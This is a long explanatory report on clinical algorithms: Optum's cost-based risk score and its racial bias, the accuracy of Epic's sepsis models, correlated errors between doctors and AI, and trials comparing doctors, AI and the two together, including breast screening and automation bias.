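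This is partly because the researchers asked the model to choose first and then give a reason. A language model writes one piece of text after another, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have influenced it. If the model gave its reasons first, they could affect the choice, but they might still leave out other things that affected it. People can also leave out influences on their choices, as the shoppers did when they never mentioned the position of the stockings.

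A patient given one of these explanations would have no grounds to suspect bias, because faster recovery is a sensible reason to choose a graft. The pattern appears only when someone compares many patients who differ in one respect. An auditor can also test a stated reason by changing one detail. If the stated reason for refusing a flap is that the patient smokes, the auditor can remove smoking from the patient's description and see whether the model's answer changes.

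Finding everyone affected by a fault is also harder with a language model than with a formula. Arkansas could look for people with cerebral palsy because the fault in its formula concerned one diagnosis code. If an insurer's model treated Black patients worse, the insurer would have to run each past request again several times, changing only the patient's race, to see which decisions might have been different. It would need the original records, the exact instructions and the same version of the model, and could not repeat the decisions if the supplier had withdrawn that version.

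Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, argue that AI could still judge complicated cases better than written rules. They say that rules can make the logic of a decision visible but work badly for a patient whose condition has changed over time. They propose training AI on the judgments of expert panels that include patients, then publicly certifying it by testing it on a separate set of cases decided by national experts.

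Such a test would measure accuracy, which the tongue cancer study could not. To detect bias and inconsistency as well, it would have to include pairs of cases that differ in one fact, and run each case more than once. The certifier would need new cases regularly, since a developer could train a model on the old ones, and would have to retest the model whenever the insurer updated it. Idaho's staff knew that their much simpler formula needed recalculating every year but had not done it.

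## Two hospital algorithms and the spread of a single fault

The formula in Arkansas set home care for about 7,000 people, but a single fault in clinical software can reach millions because companies sell the same program to hundreds of hospitals. Outside researchers have measured two such faults in detail. One was in a risk score from Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The other was in a program from the medical records company Epic Systems that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

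### A score that predicted spending

Many hospitals run care management programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use a risk score to pick patients. Health systems applied Optum's score to some 100 million people, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

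The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did not use race. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

Cost was a poor measure because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, less trust in the health system and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the white patient's care will cost $10,000 and the Black patient's will cost $8,199. A program that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the white patient higher. If the cutoff is $9,000, only the white patient gets the extra help, and the Black patient would have to become sicker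 to qualify. At the hospital's actual cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The usual check, which compared predictions with actual costs, would therefore have shown a company little sign of bias. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to compare the 10 most widely used scores, so a hospital that switched to a competitor's product might have bought one with the same fault.

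### What a different target changed

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of illnesses patients turned out to have, but a real program would have to predict that number. The 46.5% figure therefore indicates the size of the gap, not what a corrected score would achieve.

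For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new programs on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each program ranked highest.

| What the program predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
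| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, and the selected patients were sicker. It was worse at identifying patients with high costs, which matters to a hospital that runs the program to save money.

Optum then repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When Optum and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict a mix of health and cost, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. Optum still called the study's conclusion misleading, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019).

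UnitedHealth defended the model as "highly predictive of cost" and said hospitals should combine it with other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Obermeyer and colleagues examined how much doctors' review changed who was enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. Enrollment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors may not have had a free choice, but their review left most of the bias in place.

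### The first Epic sepsis model

About one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The software calculated a risk score every 15 minutes from the patient's electronic record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. They counted a stay as having an alert if the score reached 6 before the patient developed sepsis.

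| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. If staff had checked patients again every time the score was high, to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

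Researchers often rate such models by their AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.50. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic used billing codes to identify cases and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

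Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net", according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*. Tuning might have helped, but raising the threshold alone would have reduced false alarms while increasing the share of cases missed, which was already 67%.

The company also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a delay does. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, so 38 quick checks might be worth doing to find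 one such patient. But staff who see that most alerts are false may start to ignore them.

Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The Michigan study did not test whether patients did better with the model, so both results could be right. The reduction at Prisma could also reflect other improvements in care made at the same time.

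### The revised model

These figures no longer apply to hospitals that have upgraded. Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different statistical method and a widely used international definition of sepsis. Each hospital can also train the model on its own patients' records.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the model's threshold at each one so that it caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

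| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. At Michigan, the new version improved mainly by finding more cases, since the share of correct alerts was close to the 12% in the 2021 study.

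The last row of the table makes the 60% less impressive. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan. Few tools could have given much warning for these patients, but a hospital still needs another way to find them.

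Dutta and colleagues ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in 2024 without showing the scores to staff. Depending on which of three standard definitions they used, between 2,366 and 5,832 visits involved sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. With the definition Epic used for training, a balanced threshold caught 82% of cases and would have required checking 8.7 patients for each case caught.

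Results also depend on whether researchers judge a patient's highest score or every score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 per patient, with 14.5% of alerts correct, but an AUC of 0.62 per prediction, with 4% correct. The per-prediction figures are closer to what nurses experience, since they have to respond to each score as it appears, without knowing whether a higher one will follow.

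Some recent reports of poor performance describe the old version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65. Epic responded that the review mostly covered its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The studies at the four health systems and at Mass General Brigham support Epic's response as far as accuracy is concerned, but they did not measure whether the new version reduces deaths.

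### When a second opinion adds little

A program used by many doctors can also undermine a common safeguard, the second opinion. Suppose 10,000 patients have the same disease, and each doctor misses it in 10% of them. The first doctor misses 1,000. If the second doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the second finds 900 of those patients, and 100 (1% of the total) remain undiagnosed. If both doctors follow the same program, which also misses 10%, all 1,000 remain undiagnosed. Each doctor misses 10% of the patients in both cases, so measuring the doctors one at a time would not reveal the difference.

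Real doctors fall between these extremes. They learn from similar textbooks, follow the same guidelines and often read the same chart. Some patients are also hard for anyone to diagnose. Suppose 1,000 of the patients have unusual symptoms, and each doctor misses 55% of them but only 5% of the other 9,000. Each doctor still misses 1,000 patients in total. Even if the two never discuss a case, they will both miss about 325 of the same patients, more than three times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated.

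A formula covers all of these cases:

share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share each doctor misses, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Two reviewers who each miss 10% | r | Missed by both, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 100 |
| Doctors who find the same patients difficult | 0.25 | 325 |
| Two copies of one language model | 0.68 | about 710 |
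| Doctors who both follow one program | 1 | 1,000 |

The 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which measured how often copies of the same language model made the same forecasting errors. Ten copies were about as useful as 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation might differ for medical questions. Buying a second model from another company may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make similar mistakes, especially the more accurate models.

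The correlation for doctors is harder to determine, partly because it depends on which patients the researcher includes. In the example with unusual symptoms, it is 0.25 across all 10,000 patients but zero within each of the two groups. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that AI models agree too much likewise depends on the cases chosen and on what independent answers would look like.

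A program can also share errors with the doctor it is supposed to help. A later Michigan study of Epic's first model found an AUC of 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but only 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53 before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the patient data reflected doctors' suspicions. If so, the model would give its highest scores to patients doctors were already worried about, and little warning about those they had overlooked. The new version seems to depend less on doctors' actions. In the Mass General Brigham study, its AUC did not fall when the researchers used only scores from before the first blood culture, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, another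 common sepsis test.

A shared program can still be better if it is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. If it missed only 2% of patients, two doctors who followed it would miss 200 of the 10,000, fewer than the 325 missed by the two doctors who found the same patients difficult.

When hospitals use the same algorithm, the patients it fails may have nowhere else to go. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work by Bommasani and colleagues on whether systems built from shared components reject the same people every time. A patient whom Optum's score ranked too low at one hospital could get the same low rank at the next. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm everywhere makes such exclusion more likely, and considers the loss of information a stronger objection. For example, if hospitals all select patients by predicted cost,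 they can't learn from one another whether a different method would work better.

### Repairing a shared fault

As with the cerebral palsy error in Arkansas, one correction to Optum's score could reach everyone the score affected. Changing the score's target removed most of the measured bias from the scores of 3.7 million people. Correcting the same bias in thousands of doctors would mean finding out how each one chooses patients, and each might need different training. If the bias came from a faulty guideline, a medical society could rewrite the guideline but would still have to persuade doctors to follow the new version.

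In both hospital cases, correcting the fault first required outsiders to have the right data. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the information used to calculate them, and laboratory results that showed how ill the patients were. The Michigan researchers could compare Epic's scores with the records of their hospital's patients. Epic says customers could already see the model's full formula, but a formula can't show how many cases a model misses. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued to a Senate committee that regulators don't need to see a program's inner workings. He said developers should state exactly what it predicts, and an independent party should test the predictions on new data, both overall and for each group of patients.

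The companies also had to build better algorithms, and hospitals had to install them. By the time the study appeared in October 2019, Optum had confirmed the bias in its score and helped test a new target. Within days, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the score or provide evidence against the findings. But the 84% reduction in bias came from an experiment, and the researchers said only that they hoped to include such improvements in a future version. More than four years later, Obermeyer told the senators that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", referring to a whole family of products that predict cost.

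Epic replaced its first sepsis model about four years after it began selling it. It told Becker's, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began work on the new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022. Hospitals were slower to switch. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the old one, so their patients were getting scores from a model first sold seven years earlier.

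Training the new version at each hospital also makes the next repair harder. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first model's performance varied between hospitals despite using the same formula, and was worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Fitting the model to each hospital's patients addresses that problem, and an error in one hospital's records is less likely to affect patients elsewhere. But a test at one hospital now reveals less about the others, so Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the model on its own patients.

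## Trials of doctors, machines and both together

When doctors at one hospital reviewed Optum's risk scores, they left most of the racial bias in place. Some physicians and investors now make a broader claim. Once AI diagnoses and treats patients better than doctors do, they say, a doctor who checks its answers will do more harm than good. The case for removing the reviewer has three premises and a conclusion:

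1. The AI alone is more accurate than the doctor alone.
2. A doctor who reviews the AI's answers does not improve them, and may make them worse.
3. Review costs money and delays care.
4. Therefore, the AI should decide without a reviewer.

Tests on written cases increasingly support the premise about accuracy. The premise about review is harder to judge, because the main trials with real patients compared clinicians with and without AI but didn't test AI alone. The closest test of that premise comes from breast screening.

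### Supporters and opponents

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House health adviser, published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. His coauthors were Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI. The essay lists five tasks at which they say AI already matches or beats physicians: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that when AI is consistently better than people at a task, people who step in to correct it are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They also expect the gap to grow, because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it lose skills.

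According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the essay predicts that AI will be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030. A few systems already diagnose patients or renew prescriptions without a clinician. But Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) lists unsettled rules on approval, malpractice and payment among the obstacles to wider use.

The American College of Physicians says AI should have only a supporting role in clinical decisions. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop". Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, expects that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

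The argument reached a wider audience in July 2026, after OpenAI publicized a test of its model GPT-5.6. Physicians judged answers without knowing whether the model or a physician had written them. According to Recamara's *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*, they found no flaws in about a fifth to a quarter of the model's answers, compared with about a tenth of the physicians' answers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that AI is "already a better doctor than 99.99% of human doctors", quoted in Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Says AI Is 'Already a Better Doctor'* (2026).

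The test doesn't show that the model is better than 9,999 of every 10,000 doctors. Researchers would have to score thousands of doctors individually to show that. The test compared written answers, and at least three-quarters of the model's answers had a flaw.

The entrepreneur Mark Cuban replied that insurers and other intermediaries would answer every AI agent that helps doctors with "multiple adversarial agents doing all they can to delay and deny", according to Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Pushes Back on AI Doctors*. Even if a model diagnosed better than any doctor, an insurer could still refuse to pay for the treatment. Both men have money at stake. Andreessen's firm has invested in several health AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen says ChatGPT beats 99% of doctors. The evidence says no* (2026), and Cuban cofounded an online pharmacy that competes with the intermediaries.

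### The experiments behind the argument

Much of the argument goes back to a small trial of GPT-4 in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group a physician was in.

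The median score was 74% for physicians without GPT-4 and 76% for those with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated lead over the physicians without it was 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. The interval is wide partly because the model made only three attempts at each of the six cases.

No physician in this trial received a finished AI diagnosis to check, so the trial did not test review. The physicians had to decide what to ask a chatbot, which five of the 25 had never used before, whereas the researchers had refined their own instructions to the model. The physicians may have asked poor questions or held on to their first impressions, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

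Later trials found that GPT-4 could help doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about treating patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 percentage points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured procedure, in which the clinician and the model each gave an opinion and the model then compared the two. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary sources. The model alone scored 90%, so the procedure removed much of the gap between clinicians and the model, but adding a clinician did not improve on the model's score.

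*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined why expert readers gain so little from AI help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history made the readings more accurate, but on average the predictions did not, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both were based on the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist rather than to both.

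*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across more than 100 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did better when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse when the AI was better.

In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which uses AI agents to find and analyze new studies and covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. The 0.35 may also be somewhat too large, because when a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the analysis compares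 the combination with that higher score. In experiments where the person did better alone, the shortfall would be a reason to remove the AI.

### Newer models and written cases

OpenAI has released several better models since those trials. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to health questions with answers from physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated the model's higher on accuracy, completeness and the other qualities tested. On HealthBench Professional, another OpenAI test, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0 and physicians scored 43.7.

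The margin varied with the product. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's, reports that ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on the same test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and xAI's Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. OpenAI built the test and deliberately included many difficult conversations, so the scores don't show how often a model or a doctor would be wrong in ordinary practice.

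*Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (Scientific Frontline, 2026) describes a study in which a language model outperformed physicians at identifying likely diagnoses and choosing next steps in emergencies. The study used published cases and real emergency room data. The researchers concluded that such models are ready for clinical trials, which is a much weaker claim than that they are ready to replace doctors.

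Models can also diagnose well but misjudge urgency. In February 2026, researchers led by Ashwin Ramaswamy reported a test of ChatGPT Health on 60 written scenarios. According to The Next Web, ChatGPT Health failed to send 51.6% of true emergencies to the emergency room. In OpenAI's June evaluation, GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than physicians did, so the newer model may judge urgency better.

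All these tests start with information that someone has already collected. A patient may not mention chest pain unless asked, or may describe it as indigestion, but a written case usually includes the details that matter. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares such tests to medical licensing exams, which test reasoning separately from the rest of a doctor's work. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that such studies do not establish that AI is safe or effective with real patients.

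### Trials with real patients

In much of Africa, doctors are scarce and people with shorter training provide most primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o, which read the officer's notes during the visit and suggested changes.

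Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. But the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial does not show whether patients benefited. The tool did improve the records, as reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had it.

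The trial also supports the premise that people are poor judges of AI advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 visits in which the tool gave its most serious kind of warning. The panel considered 92% of the tool's responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits and rejected it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in 28%.

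However, experts who read a record may judge advice differently from a doctor who has met the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judgment at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then wrote a second plan after receiving comments from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patients, and compared the two plans for 491 of them without knowing which was which.

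The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients and said the comments were helpful. Academic doctors who read some of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The model led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections.

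The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as toward it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Giving the model the symptoms the physician had recorded improved its comments, but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physician's.

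The Nigerian study is evidence against both sides of the argument. The workers added little by filtering the advice, but following all of it would not have reliably brought their plans closer to the physician's. The study is weaker evidence about current models or fully trained doctors.

In both countries, the person worked first and the AI checked the result, which is the opposite of a doctor reviewing an AI's decision. The AI can be useful in that role. A Kenyan clinician named Njeri said the tool had prompted her to refer a child with a heart defect, "something I would have missed on any other day," according to Michigan Public. Such cases may be too rare to change a trial's average, and this one shows only that the AI caught a person's mistake.

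### Breast screening

Breast screening offers better evidence because the task is narrow and later diagnoses reveal many cancers that screening missed. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. By 2023, a Swedish study had found that AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*.

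The strongest trial is MASAI, also from Sweden, whose final results appeared in January 2026. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two, depending on the risk it estimated. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist.

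The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women (about 82 cancers), and the other group had 1.76 (about 93). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial shows that the AI method was not substantially worse on this measure. The AI method also caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, with no increase in false alarms.

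In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, software instead classified low-risk mammograms as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The researchers also had every mammogram read in the standard way, so they could compare the two methods on the same 31,301 women, according to France's Institut national du cancer. The table adds results from routine screening in Germany and Denmark, where the researchers did not assign women at random.

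| Country | Compared with double reading without AI | Cancers found | Women called back for more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Random assignment, 105,934 women | 29% more | No increase in false alarms |
| Spain | Both methods on 31,301 women | 7.3 per 1,000, up from 6.3 | 14.8% more |
| Germany | Routine practice, 463,094 women | 6.7 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 | 37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3 |
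| Denmark | Before and after AI in routine screening | 8.2 per 1,000, up from 7.0 | About 20.5% fewer |

The Spanish method reduced radiologists' work by 63.6%. Allegretto notes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the radiologists read about a third of the exams. But the share of women called back rose by more than the researchers had set as acceptable. Institut national du cancer (2026) adds that the increases in cancers found and women called back both came from ordinary digital mammograms. Neither rate changed much with tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image.

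The extra cancers must have come from the exams that radiologists read with AI support, because the software called all the unread mammograms normal. The trial therefore supports leaving low-risk exams to software, but it also shows radiologists and AI working well together on the rest. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that more women survive.

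### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A reviewer is useful only if they can tell when the AI is wrong, and automation bias makes this harder. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and showing them a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system.

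The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment may not reflect how often this happens in practice, since a good system would be wrong much less than 30% of the time. But doctors who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

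The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made the opposite mistake and gave the AI too little weight. Both habits reduce the value of review. If a doctor always accepts the AI's answer or always ignores it, the two together are no more accurate than the AI or the doctor alone.

Automation bias can also leave reviewers responsible for mistakes they were unlikely to catch. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a doctor for trusting an AI that was right the last 20 times. If it is not, hospitals cannot keep a reviewer merely to have someone to blame.

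### When review makes results worse

Whether a reviewer raises or lowers accuracy depends on two habits, correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones:

change in accuracy = (share the AI gets wrong × share of those corrected) − (share the AI gets right × share of those spoiled)

Suppose a doctor corrects half of an AI's wrong answers and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the doctor corrects 5% of all cases and introduces errors in 1.8%, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93.2%. If a new version is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same doctor corrects 1% of all cases and introduces errors in almost 2%, so accuracy falls from 98% to about 97%.

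The best reason to take Emanuel and colleagues seriously is that a reviewer who helps today could do harm after the next AI upgrade, even if they are just as careful. With the better AI, the doctor would have to overturn wrong answers at 49 times the rate at which they overturned right ones just to leave accuracy unchanged.

But the formula counts every error equally, even though medical errors differ greatly in their consequences. Suppose an AI treats 10,000 patients and makes 500 errors. Of these, 480 are minor, such as ordering an unnecessary blood test, and 20 are severe, such as sending home someone who is having a heart attack. A doctor reviewing every case catches 15 of the severe errors, which are easier to notice, and 48 of the minor ones. The doctor also changes 190 of the 9,500 correct answers, causing a minor error each time.

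Alternatively, the doctor could review only the 1,000 cases in which a mistake would be most dangerous. Suppose those are 16 of the severe errors, 34 minor errors and 950 correct answers. At roughly the same rates, the doctor would catch 12 severe errors and 3 minor ones, and change 19 correct answers to wrong ones.

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Accuracy | Cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
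| AI alone | 480 | 20 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Doctor reviews everything | 622 | 5 | 93.7% | 10,000 |
| Doctor reviews the riskiest cases | 496 | 8 | 95.0% | 1,000 |

Having a doctor review everything prevents 15 severe errors, three-quarters of the total, but adds 142 minor ones, so accuracy falls. Ignoring the doctor's time, the review is worthwhile if a severe error is at least 9.5 times as bad as a minor one. Most people would consider an untreated heart attack more than ten times as bad as an extra blood test.

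The example assumes that the doctor's own mistakes are minor. If 15 of the 190 spoiled answers led to severe harm, the doctor would cause as many severe errors as they prevented. None of the patient trials can show which assumption is more realistic. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 hospitalizations and deaths, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients.

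Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, also urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. One reason for caution is that the process improvements in Kenya, better notes and treatment plans, produced no clear improvement in patients' health.

### Dividing the work

A doctor's review takes time, and sometimes no doctor is available. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The United Kingdom has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026). For some patients, AI alone could be better than waiting months for a doctor or never seeing one.

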